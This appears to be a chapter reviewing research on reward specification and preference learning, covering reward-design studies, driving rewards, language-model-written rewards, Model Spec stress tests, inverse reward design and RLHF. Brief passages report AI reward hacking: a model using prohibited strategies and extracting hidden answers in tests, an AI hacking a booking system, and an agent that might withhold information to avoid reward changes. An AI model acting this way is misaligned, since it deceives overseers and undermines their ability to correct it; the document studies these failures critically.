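In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well people write rewards when they should have no trouble foreseeing what the task requires or expressing it. They asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, all but one of them students, to train an agent for a task called Hungry Thirsty.

The agent lives on a grid of 4 by 4 squares (6 by 6 for the first twelve participants), with food in one corner, water in another and some walls. In each of 200 steps, it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 at each step, stays thirsty until it drinks, and cannot eat while thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function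 of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A correct reward is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is. Every available algorithm could learn from this reward. But 97% of the participants added rewards meant to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of the food and water, the behaviour that earned the most reward was not the behaviour they wanted.

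The main cause was that participants judged each state separately. Of the 30, 83% reasoned along these lines: it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, it is worst to be both, and the other two states belong somewhere in between. One of them chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

This ranking of moments looks reasonable, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.3 a step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid. An agent that gets there without becoming thirsty collects $9\times0.3=2.7$ on the way and about 10 while it eats, since thirst returns after ten steps on average. It then loses 9 on the walk back to the water. The trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step, so the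 agent does better to stay at the water and never eat.

Only 30% of participants showed awareness that rewards accumulate. One of them said it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function that Booth and colleagues report for this participant gives 0.5 for that state, 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. Whether this function works depends on how far away the food is. With food three steps away, a successful trip earns about 0.7 a step, so the agent goes to eat. With food nine steps away, a successful trip earns only about 0.5 a step, and on 61% of trips the agent becomes thirsty before it arrives, so it earns more reward by staying at the water.

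Booth and colleagues also found that participants overfitted their rewards to the algorithm or settings they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm and submitted a reward that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. The 68% may overstate the problem, since comparing several discarded rewards across three algorithms gives many chances for one to beat the final choice. The computer experiments are firmer evidence. In these, they ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a single algorithm learned from them. When they changed the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07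 with the old one.

The participants had an hour, and more time might have helped. But they knew the aim exactly, and four numbers were enough to express it. Their errors were avoidable, unlike those described in the argument. A designer of a harder task should expect both avoidable and unavoidable errors.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Researchers with more time have published reward functions with similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine reward functions from the research literature to score two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine give the trip with the crash a higher score.

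Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 10 metres of progress and loses 100 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre journey, a crash halfway leaves it with $500-100=400$ points, while a parked car has none. Raising the penalty to 1,500 makes the crash worse than parking, with a score of −1,000. But a completed journey scores +1,000, so a car that crashes halfway through every second trip, or once every 15 kilometres, scores the same as a parked car.

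Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even point for all nine rewards. By their rough estimate, none required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one of the nine was for a racing video game, where this is not a flaw. They accept that a heavy penalty can teach a beginner not to drive at all, and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

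In 13 of 19 publications, the reward also prescribed how to drive, such as by keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from doing so even to move away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

### Specifications by non-experts

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), a more recent study, seems to give grounds for optimism. Its participants were recruited online, and most had never taken a course in AI. They watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a car collecting a passenger. They then had to specify the behaviour they saw, once as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and once as a reward (a table of scores).

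In the main study, 15 people wrote 45 specifications of each kind. About 47% of the rewards were correct, compared with 18% of the goals. The usual mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only along the way. For example, a goal might say that the robot is holding the suitcase, even though it puts the suitcase down at the end. Five more participants, who saw videos that marked when facts stopped being true, got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In another version, 15 people scored only the facts and not the actions, and both figures were 67%.

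Rani and colleagues conclude that people without training can specify rewards about as well as goals. That seems fair for these tasks, though participants found rewards more demanding and took about 80% longer to write them. But more than half of the rewards written in the main study were wrong, even though the tasks were very easy. Each had six or seven facts, nothing happened by chance, and participants had already watched a video of the behaviour they were supposed to produce. A designer may have to anticipate situations they haven't seen, such as a toddler on the counter.

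Participants more often included too much than too little, which counts against the usual picture of designers who forget things. But they had few facts to choose from, which may have made this the easier mistake.

### Language models as reward designers

Some researchers now have language models write reward functions. In iterative reward design, a language model reads a task description and writes several reward functions as code. A program trains an agent with each one, and the language model revises the best function based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on simulated robots. In one run, where the task was to press a button, the success rates of agents trained on a model's first eight reward functions ranged from 0% to 89%.

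The comparison includes tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark with a simulated human-like robot. People wrote a reference reward for each task. Of 67 trained agents, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward. Two of the paper's authors watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural, giving none more than 2 points out of 5. In the walking and crawling tasks, these high-scoring agents flailed about.

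This is weaker evidence against AI designers than it looks. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave the lowest mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings, so the agents with low scores must have looked about as odd as those with high scores. The researchers also wrote simple programs that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned similar scores. So the human-written reference reward is also at fault. There were only two raters, both of them also authors, but most people would agree that hopping backwards is not a normal walk.

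In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. An agent scored well on the reference reward but once pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this is enough to cause severe pain. Task descriptions usually state the goal but leave out most of how to achieve it, and here neither the AI designer nor the reference reward supplied the missing requirements.

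### Games and proofs

Some tasks have a complete specification. The rules of chess determine who has won, and no unforeseen circumstance can turn checkmate into a loss. A proof-checking program can establish whether each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it. Hungry Thirsty also has a complete specification, since its aim is a simple count. The foresight premise is false for such tasks, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

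In all these tasks, success has a formal definition and the designers care about nothing outside it. Either condition can fail more easily than one might expect. A chess program meant to keep a beginner interested needs a different objective from one meant to win. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to make sure that the statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone mistakenly writes "for every even prime number greater than 2", any claim about those numbers is provable, because none exist. The checker will accept the proof even though the mathematician learns nothing from it.

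Games and proofs are exceptions, so the argument applies only to tasks that take place partly outside a formal system. Those tasks still include driving, nursing, hiring and housework.

### When an imperfect specification is good enough

People could also accept that every specification for such tasks has gaps but deny the stakes premise. A robot vacuum cleaner whose reward ignores the order in which it cleans the rooms will satisfy nearly everybody. Contracts with gaps are good enough for buying peas. Abel and colleagues' result on near-optimal behaviour also shows that lower demands can make more tasks expressible.

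This reply is right for many products. How far it extends depends on how serious the gaps are where people use the system. A reward function that gives a crash a higher score than a parked car may do no harm in a racing game, but it is unacceptable on a road. The number of copies also matters, as with the power cuts, and so does the strength of optimisation, since a capable agent may seek out situations the designers overlooked. Designers who call a specification good enough are making a prediction about all of this, which they can't check by rereading the specification.

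### Designers revise

Designers rarely get by with writing a specification once. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their reward functions had also used trial and error. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list planned revision as one sensible reason to leave a reward incomplete, since the designer will know more later.

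This still implies that designers can't get the specification right in advance, but the conclusion is much less troubling if they can find and repair the faults in time. There is some evidence that they can. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving research, such as cars that circle forever to collect points. They think trial and error is probably the reason, since a designer who sees a car going in circles will change the reward.

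Revision works less well on faults that don't appear in the trials. The participants in Hungry Thirsty tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and more than half still submitted a faulty one. Each new agent got a random placement of food and water. One placement in three puts them in opposite corners, the layout where most failures occurred. A participant who trained only the required three agents therefore had a 30% chance of never seeing that layout.

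Some faults are also hard to see when they occur. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task with the benchmark's own score. The correlation was 0.78 for simple tasks such as pressing a button, but 0.36 for tasks with a patient, where success depends partly on force, which viewers can't see in a video even when it reaches 3,000 newtons. Language models that revised their own rewards also seemed mostly to adjust the weights of existing terms, which can't make up for a missing term. Extra rounds of revision brought less and less improvement.

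Knox and colleagues distinguish two reasons for changing a reward. If designers learn something about what they want by watching an agent, they should change the reward to match. If they change it only to make the agent learn faster, they may end up with a reward that suits one algorithm and no longer describes the task.

Revising a specification also requires a system that people can still correct. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an agent that predicts a change to its reward might withhold information to keep its current reward, though they present this as a concern for systems more advanced than those of 2018. Even when people can correct the system, revision cannot undo harm it has already caused, such as a robot crushing a patient's arm.

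### Written instructions and unstated intent

The assumption that a learning system cannot fill gaps in its specification looked much safer in 2018 than it does now. An agent that has only a reward function has no information about what people usually mean. A language model has been trained on a vast amount of text about law, manners and ordinary life, the same things people draw on to fill in the terms missing from their contracts. The language model that turned a complaint about coffee and a laptop into a rule about electronic devices filled a gap in this way.

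Companies rely on this ability when they write specifications in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, is a long public document of principles and examples for how its models should behave, and developers use such documents in training. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tests how well the Model Spec settles difficult cases. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor, but they chose OpenAI's document because it was the only detailed public one.

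The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values of a pair conflict. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely save 50%, with no caveats. They collected answers from twelve models and scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values. Three of the twelve models then judged by majority vote whether the answers of the five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, and one of these judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five.

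| 1,000 requests from each group | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which OpenAI's models disagree strongly | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues are most interested in requests on which all five models fail even though their responses differ, since this suggests that no response would have complied. (A response whose compliance was unclear also counts as a failure.) They found conflicting principles in the document. Under one, a model should assume that users have good intentions, and under others it should avoid helping with harm. For some requests with both a research use and a dangerous one, a judge can fault a refusal under the first principle and an answer under the others.

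Vague wording also caused problems. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one that contained no false statements. Two models judged the answer. o3 rated it compliant, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the principle of factual accuracy because it left out two well-established theories. The two judges agreed on 67.5% of 5,000 answers. Claude flagged 48.1% and o3 flagged 35.5%, and flagging at random at those rates would have produced about 51% agreement.

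In other cases, the document permitted too much. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some added useful safety advice. The judges found all the answers compliant, although most people would prefer the ones with advice.

The researchers built every request around a conflict and then selected the hardest, so these figures don't measure how often models misread ordinary requests. Even among the unselected requests, all five models passed on about three-quarters. A failure may also come from the model or the judges rather than the document. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read such documents better. It is fair to say that capable models fill many gaps acceptably, which is more than the argument allows, but that they fill some differently from one another.

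A model can also understand an instruction but not follow it. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers and used strategies that the tasks explicitly prohibited. Understanding better what people mean would not, by itself, have prevented this.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using the judges' disagreements to find passages that need clearer definitions or more examples. This should help with common conflicts. Clearer passages can't cover every conflict, because 3,307 values form about 5.5 million pairs, and a ruling on one pair may depend on the details of the request. For the rest, a developer has to trust the model's judgement, which comes from training data and objectives that people also chose. Even with a perfect reading of the Model Spec, somebody would still have to decide whether a science curriculum without evolution is inaccurate or merely incomplete.

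## Learning the objective from people instead

Designers who can't write a complete objective can use reward learning, in which the system infers an objective from what people do. Abbeel and Ng's driving program and the robot that learned from pushes are both examples. The system can learn from demonstrations, corrections or choices between options. It can also learn from a reward function a designer has written, if it doesn't assume that function is correct.

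### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want elsewhere. The paper compares interpreting a reward to interpreting ordinary speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, a robot can infer which true aims would have led a designer to write this reward for those situations.

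Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the true weights, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. A robot that optimises $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ collects certain average feature totals, $\tilde\varphi$. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ e^{\beta\,w^*\cdot\tilde\varphi}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how competent the designer is, as it did for the person pushing the robot arm. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights $w$:

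$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\varphi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before the robot sees the written reward. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Without this term, the method would favour any $w$ that gives high scores to all behaviour.

### The lava example

In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Its designer expects only grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava.

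To see how the update works, suppose the training map has a dirt route that crosses 10 squares and a shortcut that crosses 6, of which 4 are grass. Each square crossed reduces the reward by 1. The designer can write a reward with a penalty for grass, which sends the robot along the dirt route, or one without it, which sends the robot along the shortcut. She includes the penalty.

If each grass square is really 2 worse than a dirt square, the dirt route is worth −10 and the shortcut −14. With $\beta=1$, she would include the penalty with probability $e^{-10}/(e^{-10}+e^{-14})\approx0.98$. If grass is no worse than dirt, the routes are worth −10 and −6, and she would include it with probability about 0.02. After seeing the penalty, a robot that initially gave both possibilities equal probability would assign 98% probability to grass being worse. With a less competent designer, at $\beta=0.25$,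 it would assign 73%.

Now suppose a lava square might be worth −50, 0 or +50, each with probability one third. Neither training route crosses lava, so the designer would have been just as likely to write the same reward in all three cases. The probabilities for lava therefore stay at one third each, even though the written reward gives lava zero.

On a new map, the straight route crosses 4 squares, one of them lava, and a detour crosses 8 squares of dirt.

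| True value of a lava square | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −54 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +50 | 46 | −8 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally goes straight across the lava. So does a robot that maximises the average over the three cases, because the straight route has the best average, −4. Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot off the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route whose worst case is least bad, which here is the detour.

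The researchers acknowledge a drawback to this rule. The robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

Worst-case planning also depends on which value of each feature counts as zero. Suppose the robot records "no lava" as 1 and lava as 0, and both routes last ten time steps because it waits at the target. The detour collects 10 units of "no lava" and the straight route 9. If the worst possible weight on this feature is −50, the detour scores −508 and the straight route −454, so a robot planning for the worst case takes the straight route through the lava. Subtracting the feature's average value in training solves this, since familiar ground then counts as 0 and lava as −1. The researchers found that training averages worked best of the reference points they tried. They attribute this to the similarity of their training and test maps and expect the best choice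 to vary.

### Tests of inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on small grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the method entered lava in fewer runs than robots that took the written reward literally.

In a second test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A designer who had put all the weight on the misleading sensor would have seen the robot behave perfectly in training. The training maps gave no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so the cautious robot tended to go to a target on which both agreed.

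Both tests gave the robot features that could distinguish lava, but a designer who hadn't thought of lava would be unlikely to provide such features. The researchers therefore replaced the terrain labels with 50 raw measurements per square. When they fitted the reward directly to these measurements, the robot using their method still mostly avoided lava. When a program first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target, every method did much worse, because the program often mistook some of the lava for the target.

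The method still assumes that the true reward, or something close to it, is among those the robot considers. If the robot perceived terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wants. Someone must also tell the robot which situations the designer had in mind.

The weakest assumption of inverse reward design may be that designers' mistakes are random noise around a reward that works in training. No human designers took part in the tests. Most of the experts who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty made the same mistake, and many of their rewards failed in the environment they wrote them for. Given a reward that keeps the agent beside the water, inverse reward design would infer that the designer wanted the agent to stay there.

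### Learning from comparisons

People who can't write a good reward function can often say which of two results they prefer. Developers of language models rely on this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

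The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If options $A$ and $B$ have rewards $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, a person prefers $A$ with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose people prefer route $A$ for a coffee cup to route $B$ in 80 of 100 comparisons. The best estimate of the difference in reward is $\ln(80/20)\approx1.39$. If they also prefer $B$ to route $C$ in 80 of 100 comparisons, the difference between $A$ and $C$ should be 2.77, and the model predicts that people will choose $A$ over $C$ 94% of the time. If they choose $A$ only 60% of the time, the model is wrong for these people and routes.

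With few comparisons, the estimate is rough. After 8 choices of $A$ in 10, the estimated difference is still 1.39, but a 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.9, so the data don't firmly establish which route people prefer. After 5 choices of $A$ in 5, the best-fitting difference is infinite. Designers therefore have to add an assumption, such as that small rewards are more likely, and with little data that assumption largely determines the result.

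### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

More comparisons make these estimates more precise, but some differences between rewards never affect the choices. In the formula, adding the same amount to $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ leaves the predictions unchanged. This is often harmless, but it can change what the robot learns to do. For example, people might compare ten-second clips of a robot tidying a room, where each clip ends before the robot has finished. One possible reward gives −1 for every second until the room is tidy, and another gives +1. The second gives every clip 20 more points than the first, so both predict the same choices. But a robot trained with the first reward will hurry to finish, while one trained with the second will gain by never finishing.

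Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this ambiguity in systems that infer rewards from behaviour. They point out that several rewards usually fit the same behaviour, since people can do the same thing for different reasons. They cite earlier work that reduced the ambiguity by combining evidence from several environments. For the tidying robot, a few clips that show the room finished early would help.

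It's harder to separate what people want from how well they pursue it. If the formula includes a competence parameter $\beta$, then $\beta R$ replaces $R$, and the choices depend only on the product. Someone who avoids the grass may dislike grass and choose well, or like grass and choose badly. Changing the sign of both $\beta$ and $R$ leaves every prediction the same. Assuming that $\beta$ is positive rules out the second explanation, which is sensible, but the assumption doesn't come from the data. Skalse and Abate also cite a theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann about programs that learn the reward and the model of behaviour together from one stream of data. If such a program just selects the simplest joint explanation, some badly wrong explanations will always be available to it.

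### Wrong models of how people choose

Designers therefore have to supply a model of how people choose, and the standard ones are too simple. For example, Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of waiting, but research on human behaviour suggests that people discount the first days more steeply than later ones. Most methods also ignore people's attitudes to risk.

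The usual model of comparisons has a similar problem. In a July 2025 talk, *On Specification Data*, Booth argued that the model's assumptions don't match how people express preferences. She reported that an alternative she helped develop did better in theory and in experiments.

A mismatch could arise because people judge a clip by where it is leading. Suppose a delivery robot receives −1 per second until it arrives. In clip $A$ it keeps driving down a dead end for ten seconds, and in clip $B$ it spends ten seconds turning round. Both clips have a total reward of −10, so the standard model predicts an even split. If 90% of people prefer $B$, the program has to assign about 2.2 points of extra reward to something in $B$ to fit their choices. It might reward the turn itself, and a robot trained on that reward could gain by turning round repeatedly.

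Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate one reduced them. But they think no model of human choice will ever be completely right, so designers need to know how much error they can tolerate. Skalse and Abate derive mathematical conditions for tolerable error under several standard models.

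### The options shown and the people asked

A choice is informative only relative to the alternatives. If a woman carries her coffee through the kitchen, a robot may infer that she dislikes the hall, when in fact the hall door was locked. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong assumption about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward. Asking people to compare two options avoids part of this problem because the program supplies both options.

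The designers still decide which pairs to show people. *Asking Smarter Questions* used simulated routes because having a real robot follow arbitrary routes isn't safe. A safety filter would remove the danger, but it would also remove examples of bad behaviour. The paper cites evidence that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people would reject.

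Raters may disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of them prefer long answers nine times out of ten, and the other 40% prefer short ones just as often. Long answers then win $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=58\%$ of comparisons. A single reward model fitted to all the raters learns a mild preference for long answers, 0.32 in log-odds, that none of them has, since each rater's preference is about 2.2 in one direction or the other.

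Raters can also be wrong about what they are approving. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees only a successful booking and approves. Dragan also mentions people who prefer a convincing answer to a correct one because they don't know the facts. She describes a study of tasks with a known true reward, in which human evaluators rated a model more highly after RLHF although its actual performance had got worse.

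### Features that are good in small amounts

Dragan's talk also covers features that people like in small amounts and dislike in large ones. A few emojis may make an answer friendlier, and some persuasion may help a student keep working. Suppose an answer with $e$ emojis has a true value of $e-e^2/4$, and that raters see only answers with none, one or two. These are worth 0, 0.75 and 1, and the line $0.5e$ fits them fairly well. For an answer with ten emojis, the line gives a reward of 5, but the true value is −15.

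As with lava, the raters never said whether ten emojis are good. Dragan's remedy is for the system to keep a range of possible rewards instead of settling on one, so that it remains uncertain about cases the comparisons don't cover. But she adds that this doesn't help when feedback is systematically biased. If users keep approving hacked bookings, a system that starts out uncertain will become more confident that hacking is fine.

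Dragan largely accepts that a modern language model already knows that people don't want this. She says that in about 2015 she worried that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a house of cards without realising that anybody cared about it, but that language models now know better. Her concern is that training uses a reward fitted to people's feedback as the objective, instead of using this knowledge.

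She thinks asking the model directly is promising, but she found its answers unreliable. When she asked in 2024 whether it would make people falsely believe that they were happy if real improvement was too costly, the model refused when told to explain its answer and agreed when told to say only yes or no. Newer models may be more consistent, but designers who want to use a model's judgement as an objective can still test it by rephrasing the question and seeing whether the answer changes.

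### When an accurate reward model leads to bad behaviour

Designers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small theoretical example that helps to explain why a good result on this test isn't enough. In his model, the learned reward $r$ mixes true quality $q$ with a spurious feature $s$:

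$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$$

The spurious feature could be a confident tone, for instance. Gans sets $\alpha=0.6$ and considers three possible answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Share before training | True quality $q$ | Spurious feature $s$ | Learned reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Across the answers the model gives before training, the learned reward has a correlation of about 0.88 with true quality. If designers draw pairs of different answers from the model at this stage, the better answer has the higher learned reward 92% of the time, because nearly every pair consists of the first two answers. But the worst answer has the highest learned reward of all.

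RLHF then changes the share of each answer. If $\pi_0(z)$ is the share of answer $z$ before training, its share afterwards is proportional to

$$\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\lambda}$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ means that training pursues the reward more aggressively and keeps the model less close to its original behaviour. With Gans's numbers, the formula gives these results:

| $\lambda$ | Average learned reward | Average true quality | Share of the third answer |
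|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.002 | 0.64 | 0.40 | over 99% |

Moderate training improves the answers, but aggressive training makes them much worse while the learned reward keeps rising. The recommender system in the earlier example followed the same pattern, though its designers wrote the proxy by hand.

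A more accurate reward model might not prevent this. If the third answer made up one in 1,000 answers before training, the reward model would be right about 99.6% of the test pairs and would still give the worst answer the highest score. A random set of 500 such pairs would have about a 14% chance of not including that answer at all. Designers would do better to collect new comparisons after some training, when the third answer is common enough for raters to see it, though this works only if the raters can tell that it is bad.

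Gans chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't show how often it occurs. The chatbot ratings that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed do suggest that answer length may be one spurious feature.

Gans also considers people who want different things. For example, a short answer might score 0.9 for brevity and 0.3 for detail, and a long one the reverse. A developer who trains with a weight of 0.7 on detail and 0.3 on brevity values the long answer at 0.72 and the short one at 0.48, and aggressive training will leave only the long one. A user with the opposite weights then gets an answer worth 0.48 to her, when the short one would have been worth 0.72. Gans suggests training less aggressively, or producing several answers and selecting one according to the user's weights. The second option takes more computing time for every request and requires the system to find out the user's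 weights.

### Changing the objective at intervals

People can also correct an objective while the system is running. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model of the recommender so that, at regular intervals, a person gives the machine a new proxy based on the current state of the world. They show that, in theory, this benefits the person even under adversarial assumptions.

In the example with four attributes, suppose the designers first check when revenue plus engagement has reached 14 and utility is back down to 16. They can then tell the system to raise diversity and well-being instead, and utility will climb to its maximum of 20 again before it falls.

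Each proxy can therefore be incomplete, as long as the designers replace it in time. This is easier than specifying a complete objective, but they still have to know which attributes have become scarce, including those the proxy left out because they were too hard to measure. As with any revision, the damage must also be reversible and happen slowly enough for the designers to notice it.

### Looking for failures before deployment

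In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) try to find failures before they do harm. A designer writes a reward for a few simulated environments, and the program treats it as evidence about the true reward, as inverse reward design does. The program then searches for a new environment in which the designer's revised reward would most reduce its uncertainty about the true one. The designer sees how the robot would behave there and revises the reward.

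An environment is uninformative if every reward that is still plausible leads to the same behaviour in it. The program therefore tends to propose environments where the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, and the current reward often fails there. If the simulator contained lava, the program could ask about it directly, and the robot would not have to avoid both lava and gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had suggested follow-up questions of this kind.

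He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to move into the left-hand lane, with six features such as speed and distance from other cars. With simulated designers, whose true reward the researchers knew, the method found better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. The designer had often dealt with crowded roads already, even though they look like the hardest test. In one environment the method proposed, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

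They also asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to revise rewards over four rounds. The experts' final rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, when the program chose the environments. Some of the failures the program found, including several near-collisions, broke none of the seven rules the researchers used for scoring, so a program that searched only for broken rules would have missed them.

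The method finds failures sooner, but the designer still has to recognise bad behaviour and write a reward that corrects it. She can add a feature between rounds, and the program then recalculates what all her earlier rewards imply. But the program can propose only environments that the simulator can produce, so if nobody included children in the simulation, it will never propose one with a child in the road.

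### Questions about neglected features

The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* requires less of the person. She first demonstrates a task, such as carrying coffee past a laptop and another person. It's hard to attend to everything at once, so she may keep the cup well away from the laptop but pay little attention to the other person. The program uses the variance in her demonstrations to detect which features she neglected, and a language model picks out the features that seem irrelevant to the task.

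The program keeps what it learned about the features she handled well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows her pairs of routes, and she picks the one she prefers in each pair. Because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the most informative pairs differ in those features. The program can also show her which feature is uncertain and prompt her to focus on it.

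In simulations with ten initial demonstrations, this raised the reward of the chosen routes by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard questions that start from everything in the demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting.

The explanations had a drawback. When the program asks someone to focus on one feature, it assumes her answer depends only on that feature and drops the others from the Bradley–Terry formula. If she rejects a route because it passes over the laptop, the program may wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind the cup coming close to people. Even when simulated people followed the instruction perfectly, the results with a single neglected feature improved at first and then got worse. The answers showed how people felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others.

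In a study with 12 participants, the targeted questions and the explanations each led to a better reward, and they worked best together. Participants found the questions easier to answer with an explanation. They also reported less physical effort than a separate group who had moved a robot arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to choose the balance themselves.

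The researchers told the program which feature was underspecified, so these results depend on a correct diagnosis. In ordinary use, the program would have to identify that feature itself, and if it mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it would discard a good estimate. The feature must also already be on the program's list of features. The researchers told participants which four aims the robot should pursue, so the study tested how well people can convey an objective they have been given. Someone who is still deciding how close a cup may come to her laptop might answer less consistently.
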